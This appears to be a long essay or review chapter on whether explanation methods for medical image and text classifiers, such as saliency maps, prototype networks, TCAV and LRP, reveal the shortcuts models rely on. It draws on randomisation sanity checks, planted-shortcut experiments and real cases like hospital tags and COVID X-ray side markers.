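The cause of an output may not be a good reason for it, as with the Chancellor's sugar tax. *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) gives a medical example. To find the L1 vertebra on a scan, a radiologist goes down the spine to the last vertebra with ribs and takes the next one. Elton's own networks were brittle, which suggested that they used some other method, perhaps looking for a bright object just above the kidneys. Both methods usually lead to the same bone. But being just above the kidneys is weaker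 evidence that a bone is L1, and it would mislead in a patient whose kidneys sit unusually low.

A stated reason is a network's reason for an output only if it is true of the case, supports the answer for this patient, and is something the output depended on. The radiologist can check the first two conditions against the film and her own training, but someone has to test the network to check the third.

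Elton discusses two networks that classify lung nodules as cancerous or not. They also score visual attributes that clinicians consider relevant, such as how spiky a nodule's edge is. Their developers presented these scores as explanations of the diagnosis because each network computes both from the same early layers. Elton objects that the developers gave no evidence that the scores had anything to do with the diagnosis. Such a network might correctly report a spiky edge, which might suggest cancer, while its diagnosis depended on something else. The radiologist would then have a useful observation about the nodule but no information about when the diagnosis was likely to fail.

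Elton suggests a way to measure the connection. Let *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on be the numbers in the last layer that the two parts share, *D* the diagnosis and *A* an attribute score. The proposed measure is

R(A) = Σ MI(Lᵢ, D) × MI(Lᵢ, A)

where MI is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity carries no information about the other. A high total shows that the same parts of the layer are informative about both outputs. Like finding the hospital tag inside a network, this falls short of showing dependence.

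Elton also suggests training a second model to predict the diagnosis from the attribute scores alone. If it is less accurate than the network, the network must be using something besides those attributes. But even if it is equally accurate, the network might still have used something else that is correlated with them. A more direct test would be to smooth the nodule's edge in the image and see whether the diagnosis changes.

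### Relying on the record

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Explanations matter much less if this view is applied to networks. Grote traces the medical version to Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs work. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that current explanation methods can support decisions about individual patients, and they recommend rigorous validation inside and outside the hospital where a model was developed.

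*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that explanations can do harm because clinicians find it hard not to read them as statements about causes. Clinicians may then become more confident in a mistaken belief, or reject a useful model because its explanation conflicts with what they know. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) reviews the criticisms of explanation methods and concludes that none would justify giving up on better methods, especially in medicine, where more oversight is desirable.

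Not all reliabilists think accuracy is enough. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls good performance necessary but "certainly not sufficient". He discusses a 2016 network by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang that sorted ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.95, meaning that it would rank a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán still thinks that nobody could be justified in believing from this output that a person is a criminal, because the network has no connection to anything researchers know about crime. Besides technical performance, he wants evidence that a system incorporates relevant expert knowledge and that the scientific community has scrutinised its results.

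The main objection is that a model's record of reliability may not hold outside the population in which it was established. Durán himself says that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Despite its reported success in the United States, only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched or came close to local clinicians' judgments. Grote argues that this makes London's comparison with drugs misleading. The results of a good drug trial often carry over to ordinary patients if the trial included all the relevant groups, whereas a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. A model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but in Thailand poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade.

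Using a model can also change the population. Durán describes a system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but doctors had wrongly assumed that it compared patients who received the same care. If a hospital sent these patients home because of their low scores, they would lose the extra care that presumably kept their risk low. The model's record would then no longer apply to them.

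Grote notes that even within the validated population, a model's overall performance may not establish how reliable it is in a particular case. Suppose a network is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, including 930 of the 960 who could stand for the X-ray but only 20 of the 40 who had to lie down. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but for a patient who can't stand, the more relevant figure is 50%, an estimate based on only 40 people.

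A consistent reliabilist has to say that a model's record doesn't justify belief in its output for a patient outside the validated population. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) include "do-not-use" triggers and stress tests for foreseeable distribution shifts in the evidence of reliability they look for. This is sensible, but many models lack even the basic evidence. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) found that medical AI studies rarely include external validation or measures of uncertainty.

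A trigger must also detect unusual patients. Elton proposes a warning light that comes on when a case falls outside the *convex hull* of the training data, the smallest region that contains every training case and the straight line between any two of its own points. In the example of disease and position, each patient can be written as a pair of numbers (disease, position). Sick patients in the training data are at (1, 1) and healthy ones at (0, 0), so the hull is the line between these points. A sick patient in the healthy position is at (1, 0), which is off the line, so the light comes on.

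Real images have far more than two dimensions, and Elton recommends reducing their number first. A natural way is to keep only the direction in which the training data vary, which here means averaging the two numbers. The training patients are then at 0 and 1 and the new patient is at 0.5, so the light stays off when it should have come on.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should design models for such decisions that a person can follow from input to output, instead of building opaque models and then trying to explain them. The explanation of a model that can be followed this way is its own calculation, so it is always faithful. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box.

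People often assume that readable models are less accurate. According to Grote, Rudin thinks that better data and more careful modelling can close much of the gap. Elton is sceptical, because the best systems in many fields are deep networks, and even heavily compressed models need at least 100,000 parameters to do well on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. *No silver bullet* points out that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and argues that such models need explaining too.

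Grote favours Rudin's approach for medicine, but in the form of deep networks with readable parts. The best-known design for images is ProtoPNet, which Rudin and several colleagues introduced in 2019. It divides an image into a grid and turns each region into a list of numbers, *z*. It also learns a set of prototypes, *p*, which are lists of the same length. Near the end of training, each prototype takes on the values of the closest patch from a training image of its class, so that users can see a picture of it. The similarity between a region and a prototype is

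s = log[(‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε)]

where ‖*z* − *p*‖ is the distance between the two lists and ε is a small positive number. The score is high when the distance is close to zero, and shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. The network finds the best match for each prototype anywhere in the image and adds up these scores, with weights, to choose a class. A user can see each matching region next to its prototype.

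Grote's main example is a 2021 mammography network of this kind, by Barnett and colleagues. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions in some of the training images, and the training procedure penalised the network for using irrelevant regions. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have compared.

A match between lists of numbers is useful as an explanation only if it corresponds to a resemblance that people can see. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether it does in ProtoPNets that identified bird species. In one photograph, the network correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. The researchers altered the photograph to move the match, changing the pixels by at most 8 parts in 255, which is too little for a person to notice. The network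 still named the right species, but it now found the head prototype in the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity score.

Such noise is unlikely to occur by accident, so their other experiment is more relevant to hospitals. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. When the trained networks were tested on uncompressed photographs of those species, similarity scores fell sharply and accuracy dropped, although the compressed and uncompressed versions looked alike to a person. The networks had partly relied on traces of compression, and the displayed matches gave no useful sign of this. Hoffmann and colleagues trained only three networks for each experiment. They found that countermeasures such as varying the training images made the networks more robust but somewhat less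 accurate. They intend their results as a warning and still consider prototypes useful in general.

Later designs have not removed the problem. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 papers and concluded that the gap between human and computed similarity remains unresolved. A match doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture produced it, and medical versions often have difficulty capturing the relevant part of the image.

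Oh and Jin's argument helps explain why. They argue that a designer who builds the structure of the phenomenon into a model has to supply that structure, and that the model remains unconstrained at any level of detail the designer leaves open. The designers of ProtoPNet, for example, required it to compare parts of images but left it to learn what makes two parts similar.

A readable model's usefulness for a patient outside the validated population therefore depends on how much of its computation a person can follow. If a short formula for the risk of kidney failure adds points for a blood test, a doctor can see at once that the formula makes no sense for someone already on dialysis. For a prototype network, the change from compressed to uncompressed photographs was a distribution shift, and a person looking at the matches would not have noticed it. One prototype design, PIP-Net, can abstain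 when it finds no confident match, but this protects the patient only if the network doesn't find a confident false match.

### Explanations as hypotheses

Sullivan and the philosopher Carlos Zednik expect less of explanations. As Oh and Jin present their views, Sullivan compares deep networks to the highly idealised models that scientists already use. Such a model can yield how-possibly explanations without resembling its target, as long as something outside the model connects the two. Zednik similarly sees explanation methods as tools for exploration. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes the related position that an explanation can be true within limits its users openly acknowledge.

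With this approach, an explanation can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong. Durán describes a case from 2020 in which researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches for drugs, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system's map of biological relationships showed that the drug acts on a protein that helps the virus enter cells, and also on signalling proteins called JAK1 and JAK2. Critics replied that blocking those signals would weaken the body's own antiviral response, which could endanger some patients, particularly those with weak immune systems. The original researchers largely agreed, and later laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug. Because the mechanism was stated, critics could work out which patients the recommendation might harm, which they could not have done from an accuracy figure. However, the map drew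 on established biology, whereas a heat map only marks a region.

A scientist can wait for an experiment to test a hypothesis, but a radiologist may have to decide today. She also has two hypotheses to test. One is about the network, for instance that its output depended on the patient's position, and with the right software she could check this quickly by editing the image. The other is about the patient, and testing it may require another scan or a biopsy.

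On this view, the network's answer about a patient outside the validated population is only a suggestion, and its value depends on how much work it takes to check. If the edit shows that the network relied on position, the radiologist knows to ignore its answer, but she still has to find out whether the patient is sick.

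## Tests of explanation methods on models whose workings are known

An engineer who doesn't know which rule the knee network uses can't check a saliency map against that rule. Researchers get around this by building or altering a network so that they know in advance what a correct explanation would contain, then testing whether a method produces it.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that "ground truth" can mean either the features that determine the correct answer, such as the disease sign in the knee, or the features that influence the model's output, which may include a hospital tag. A test of faithfulness needs the features that influence the output, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs. A network that recognises birds may also use the background, so an outline of the bird can't be used to test faithfulness. *How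 to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial images, in which circles, squares and triangles of random colour, size and position lie on top of crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The scenes carry no information about the shapes, so a map that credits the scene is wrong.

### Scrambling the network

A cruder approach is to destroy what a network has learned and see whether its saliency maps change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until all the weights were random. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. In a separate test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than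 guessing on new images, so its saliency maps shouldn't look like those of a network that learned the real task.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but two related methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's. Neither method's maps changed noticeably, however much of the network the researchers randomised. Training the network on shuffled labels changed Guided Backpropagation's maps somewhat, but they still highlighted parts of the image that a viewer would find plausible. Both methods' maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any network.

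The outline of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients maps after several blocks of the network had become random, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. A viewer who saw only the size of the scores would have missed the change in signs. The outline remained because Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope at each pixel by the difference between that pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, the bright parts of the picture stay visible whatever the slopes are.

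If a method produces the same map for a trained network and a random one, the knee engineer can't use it to tell rule "*s*" from rule "*t*".

### Replies to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that two maps may agree because of the task. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains a digit and nothing else. A trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may highlight it too because there is nothing else to respond to. In their terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on. They propose averaging the difference between the maps over the various tasks an image could belong to:

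Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here *S* is the saliency map, *M*ₜ is a network trained on task *t*, and *M*′ is an untrained network. The 2018 tests used only the natural task for each image.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use an unusual part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to say whether a digit was complete. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks. On the paired photographs, the trained network's map focused on the espresso, while the untrained network's map covered both pictures. The evidence consists of example maps, but these are enough to refute the claim that the method's output does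 not depend on the network at all. A knee film with a tag in the corner is arguably more like these paired images than like a lone digit.

The results also depend on the type of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the tests on BERT, a language model they had trained further to label sentences as positive or negative. When they randomised its layers, Integrated Gradients gave the words scores almost unrelated to the original ones. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers add up the attributions over the list to get one score per word. Positive and negative attributions tend to cancel, so little of the input's own pattern survives. On images, they confirmed that the multiplier was responsible for the earlier result. Without it, the similarity between the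 maps before and after randomisation fell by almost half.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the way the test measures similarity. Researchers often use the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares matching patches *A* and *B* of two maps:

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

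The μ terms are the average values in the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If both patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor shrinks to C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is usually tiny. A method that drew random noise every time would therefore get a top score on the test. Gradient maps are similarly noisy, which partly explains why the gradient did so well.

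Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the layers above can make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay dark in the map. In one network with connections that carry signals around a layer, the scores for different classes remained correlated with the originals after a layer was randomised. Binder and colleagues also tested the methods by covering parts of an image with a blurred copy and measuring the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation did much better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients on this test, the reverse of their ranking under randomisation, although both tests are sensible.

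None of these critics disputes that a useful explanation must depend on the network, but their work means that a method's result on one task, whether a pass or a failure, is weak grounds for trusting or discarding it.

Researchers have since extended the idea to sparse autoencoders, which redescribe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features that people hope they can name. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that common quality scores for these features were often similar whether the language model was trained or random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on using the features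 to edit the model's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people when its brain scans were analysed by a standard method. The paper recommends analysing a randomised network alongside every trained one, though it calls this a low bar.

### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

A random network has no shortcut, so these tests can't show whether a method would reveal one. To test that, researchers have to plant a shortcut and confirm that the network uses it. Adebayo and colleagues did this in the 2022 study that introduced the knee engineer.

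The researchers used hand X-rays that show a child's stage of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they marked the training images of a single class, such as the X-rays of children before puberty. The mark was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They trained five networks from different random seeds for each condition.

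To check whether a network relied on a mark, the researchers calculated a *spurious score*. They added the mark to unmarked images that the network did not assign to the marked class, then measured the fraction that switched to that class. They called a network "spurious" if its score for one of the marks was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every mark and every class. The comparison therefore excludes networks that relied on a mark only moderately.

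Three measures then compare the explanations, using SSIM in the case of saliency maps:

- *Known-signal detection* compares the spurious network's maps of marked images with an ideal map that highlights only the mark. A high value is good.
- *Cause for concern* compares the two networks' maps of unmarked images. A high value means that the maps would give an engineer no warning.
- *False alarm* compares the two networks' maps of marked images. A high value means that the maps could cast suspicion on a sound network.

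The table gives the averages for bone development. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Mark and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
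| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps usually highlighted a tag that the network relied on, and the stripes gave similar results. The maps mostly failed to show reliance on the blur. The knee networks were harder to diagnose, with known-signal scores of about 0.5 for every method except Guided Backpropagation.

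The maps also highlighted tags that a network didn't rely on. The researchers compared the normal networks' maps of tagged images with the ideal map for a spurious network, and the similarity was above 0.4 for every method on every task. For the gradient on dog breeds it was 0.76, higher than the 0.71 for networks that did use the tag. This is possibly because tags have sharp edges, which some of these methods pick out anyway. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag would have learned very little about whether the network used it.

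The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. A value of 0.37 indicates weak similarity, so the gradient maps of the two networks did differ on untagged films. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. I think this is because an engineer has only one network, with no matching shortcut-free network to compare it with, and a map that looks different doesn't identify the tag as the shortcut.

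TCAV tests whether a network responds to a concept the user supplies. When the researchers supplied the tag, the stripes and the blur as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between normal and spurious networks. A variant called ACE finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

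The researchers also ranked the training images by their influence on a decision. For a marked image, the spurious networks' top-ranked training images included more marked ones, which would be a useful clue for someone already looking at marks. A common quality measure for such rankings is the share of top-ranked images from the correct class. But this share rose when the network used a shortcut, so an engineer who relied on it would have become more confident in the worse network.

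### Two hundred people and a dog-breed network

An explanation that measures well may still not be useful to people, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or no explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each dog-breed network for use. The researchers told only a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were as follows.

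| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the spurious networks with any of the explanations. Among those who knew about possible shortcuts, only the TCAV group conclusively rejected them. TCAV probably helped because it attaches a score to a named concept, so a participant who had heard about the tag could look up its score.

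The medians are weak evidence of a smaller effect. Uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious network one point below the normal one, while those without explanations rated the two equally. But a rating of 3 would be unlikely to stop a hospital from using a network, and medians on a five-point scale are coarse. A quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning, and no participant had to judge an X-ray, so the study is better evidence about the explanations than about radiologists.

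### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute both the measures and the pessimistic conclusion. The measures use different units for saliency maps, concepts and training images, so they can't show which type of explanation works best. Scores can also be hard to interpret within one type. In a test by Cardozo and colleagues, an ideal set of heat maps had a known-signal score of 1.000, and a set of pure noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two random images score almost zero on SSIM. The SSIM formula can produce both results because its constants dominate when the values in a map vary very little. Differences in scaling are therefore a possible explanation for the discrepancy.

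Instead, they test whether a classifier can detect from an explanation that a network uses a shortcut. For each planted mark, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it on simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each type and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

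Every type of explanation gave an accuracy above 0.5. On one collection of shapes, heat maps from Integrated Gradients gave accuracies of 1.00 for a planted square, 0.996 for a stripe and 0.987 for noise spread over the whole image. On the other collection, their accuracies were between 0.72 and 0.83, and influential training images gave higher ones. Surprisingly, the classifier often succeeded on unmarked images from an unrelated class, even though a person would have seen nothing suspicious in those heat maps.

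This is good evidence that the maps contain traces of a shortcut, but the shortcut was not really unknown. The classifier had learned from 140 networks whose status the researchers knew, and half of those networks used the mark it had to detect. A hospital with one network has no such collection. It could try to build one by planting marks in its own archive, but it would have to guess what sort of mark to plant.

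### Planted shortcuts in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) report the most encouraging medical results in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the diseased training images. The test images had the same proportion of marks. As that proportion rose, the networks' measured performance rose to almost perfect.

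Their main measure is the share of a mark's pixels that rank in the top 10% of pixels by score. They calculated it only for images in which adding the mark reversed the network's answer, so they knew that the mark mattered. SHAP did best of the five post-hoc methods. It found the tag extremely well but the bright lines poorly, probably because it scores whole patches of the image and a small tag fits inside a patch. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the marks about equally whether or not the network relied on them.

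Attri-Net, a network designed to be readable, gave the most balanced results overall. It draws a map for each disease and calculates the diagnosis from that map with a simple formula. It was the only method that showed the bright lines in a way people could easily interpret.

These findings conflict less with those of Adebayo and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Their 2022 study tested only gradient-based saliency maps, not SHAP, and such maps also did poorly on Sun and colleagues' chest X-rays. SHAP hides parts of an image and measures the effect, so it has a good chance of finding a tag that is present and decisive. But Sun and colleagues' main measure requires knowing where each mark is, and their second, which compares explanations of the same image with and without the mark, requires knowing what to add. They did not test whether SHAP would reveal the problem to someone who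 had only untagged films, or whether a radiologist would notice it, and they name experiments with people as the next step.

### Coughs, patches and coloured blocks

Recent studies have planted shortcuts in other kinds of data. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, added coughs to the "happy" clips in a collection of emotional speech. The network's AUC for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943. They explained its decisions with a method much like LIME, but silenced stretches of sound instead of greying out patches of an image. The explanations distinguished the coughs from the rest of the clip with an AUC of 0.92.

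Bolaños and colleagues think this would expose the problem to a developer who knew nothing about the coughs. That seems plausible, since anyone can play the highlighted second of audio and hear a cough. But in the example they show, the network trained on the original clips also gave some weight to the cough. They consider this reasonable because that network's training clips probably contained few coughs, so an unexpected one could affect its score.

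Their study also shows why known answers are useful. A popular check that doesn't need them removes the parts of an input that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. On drum recordings, this check ranked SHAP as the best method, but SHAP was the worst at locating the drum beats that the network had to count. The known answers were also flawed, because they marked the nearly silent end of each beat as important. When the researchers marked only the first quarter of a second of each beat, the method that was best at locating beats became almost perfect, and the ranking stayed the same.

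Other studies vary how often the shortcut appears and check whether the explanation changes to match. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a patch on a growing share of dog pictures and found that its method attributed a growing share of the prediction to the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) ran a similar test with coloured blocks. As networks came to depend on the blocks, their accuracy on clean images fell, and so did the importance that its method assigned to real concepts, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. Three versions of an older concept method did not track the change reliably. Graded tests are closer to practice than comparisons of extremes, because a real network may use a shortcut only some of the time.

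### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

A planted shortcut is usually easy to find because it is a single mark in a known place, correlates almost perfectly with one class, and can't be mistaken for a symptom. If a method misses such a shortcut, as the saliency maps missed the blur, there is little reason to expect it to find a subtler one. Success is less informative, because other shortcuts may be features such as a patient's age or position, which have no outline for a map to highlight.

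Even after planting a mark, researchers don't fully know what the network relies on. The ideal map in the 2022 study credits only the tag, but a network with a spurious score of 0.9 may also use the bones. A "normal" network may respond slightly to a tag, as the speech network did to a cough, so some of the false alarms could correctly reflect a weak influence. Planted marks can also have unintended effects. In *Attri-Net* (2024), researchers put a tag only on X-rays of enlarged hearts, yet faint traces of it appeared in the network's explanation for edema, a build-up of fluid. The two conditions often occur together, so the tag had become a clue to both.

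In all these experiments, the researchers could also add or remove the mark to test directly whether the model relied on it, as the engineer could if she knew what to try. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) narrows the search by looking for training examples that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label differs from the one that usually goes with it. If the classifier gives the usual label to these examples more often than when the cue is absent, the cue is worth testing further. In the knee archive, however, every tagged film shows arthritis, so there are no such examples and someone would have to create them.

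An AI agent can also do the guessing. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 vision systems with known dependencies by joining two detectors. For example, a system might combine a bird detector with a beach detector and lower its bird score if there is no beach. Their agent, which runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives no hint about the dependency. It proposes an explanation, generates or edits images to test it, and starts again if the system's scores don't match its predictions. Its explanations predicted the systems' behaviour better than those of simpler agents, although it did less well with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that gave higher scores to aprons worn by men. Language models have since improved a great deal, so a current agent would probably do better.

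The agent had most trouble with systems that accepted either of two clues. It found both clues in only one of five such cases, compared with four of five when a system needed both at once. Li and colleagues suspect that it stopped looking once it had found one. If a knee network diagnosed arthritis from either the disease sign or the tag, an agent might likewise confirm that the network responds to the disease sign and stop there. The hospital would then not learn that a tag on a healthy patient's film also produces a diagnosis of arthritis.

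## Shortcuts found in real image and text models

When researchers plant a tag, they know what a good explanation should highlight. With an ordinary model, someone has to notice that something may be wrong, guess which feature is responsible, and check the guess. In the published cases, explanations mostly helped people guess the feature.

### Snow and a copyright tag

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created the best-known case to demonstrate LIME. They trained a classifier on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong, for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted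 it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations clearly helped, but nearly half the students had already suspected the snow from predictions that included these two errors, and the knee engineer has no such errors to examine.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) reports a shortcut that an image classifier learned without any researcher planting it. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around him. The classifier was an older kind of model, not a deep network, but it recognised horses about as well as a deep network did. Its heat maps often highlighted a corner of the picture where a photographer's copyright tag appeared. The researchers confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag by editing pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse,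 and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it "horse".

The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which starts with the output score and passes it back through the model layer by layer. If unit *j* has relevance *R*ⱼ, then each unit *i* that feeds into it receives

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the amount that *i* contributed to *j*. A unit with a relevance of 10 that received 3 from one input and 2 from another would pass back 6 and 4. In this basic version, the pixel scores add up to the output.

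Nobody can look through thousands of such maps, and many will look fine because the picture has no tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which computes a map for every picture and groups pictures with similar maps for a person to inspect. A cluster of horse pictures whose maps all highlight the same corner is much easier to notice than a single odd map.

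### Scanners, drains and markers

In medicine, the first clue to a shortcut has often come from the data. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays. The networks identified the scanner model perfectly (AUC 1.00) and partly predicted whether a doctor had marked the scan as a priority. They detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. To find out how much of this came from the fracture itself, the researchers balanced other variables between test patients with and without fractures. The AUC fell to 0.67 when they balanced patient traits such as age, and to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when they also balanced hospital variables such as the scanner.

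This discovery did not require a heat map. It shows that the network's success depended on these variables together, but it doesn't isolate the scanner's effect or explain the decision about any one patient.

Some shortcuts are signs of treatment. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the chest drain that doctors inserted to treat it, so a network can score well by finding patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two public X-ray collections when the researchers excluded images with drains.

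The most thorough investigation of this kind is DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), a preprint of a paper published in 2021. Philosophers have since used it to argue that a faithful explanation is not enough. DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect shortcuts before they trained anything, because developers of COVID-19 detectors had been taking positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Any systematic difference between the sources would therefore predict the disease perfectly. The researchers recreated this arrangement with 408 positive images, collected largely from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital.

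The resulting networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish region. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where both classes came from the same region, also did much worse elsewhere. The researchers considered other explanations for the drop, but simpler models did no better, and it did not help to count a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

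DeGrave and colleagues turned to saliency maps only after that. They used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, in this case the COVID-negative training images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the image, the area around the shoulders and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. For more clues, they trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

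Finally, the researchers edited the X-rays by swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The network's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four swaps raised the negative image's odds more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

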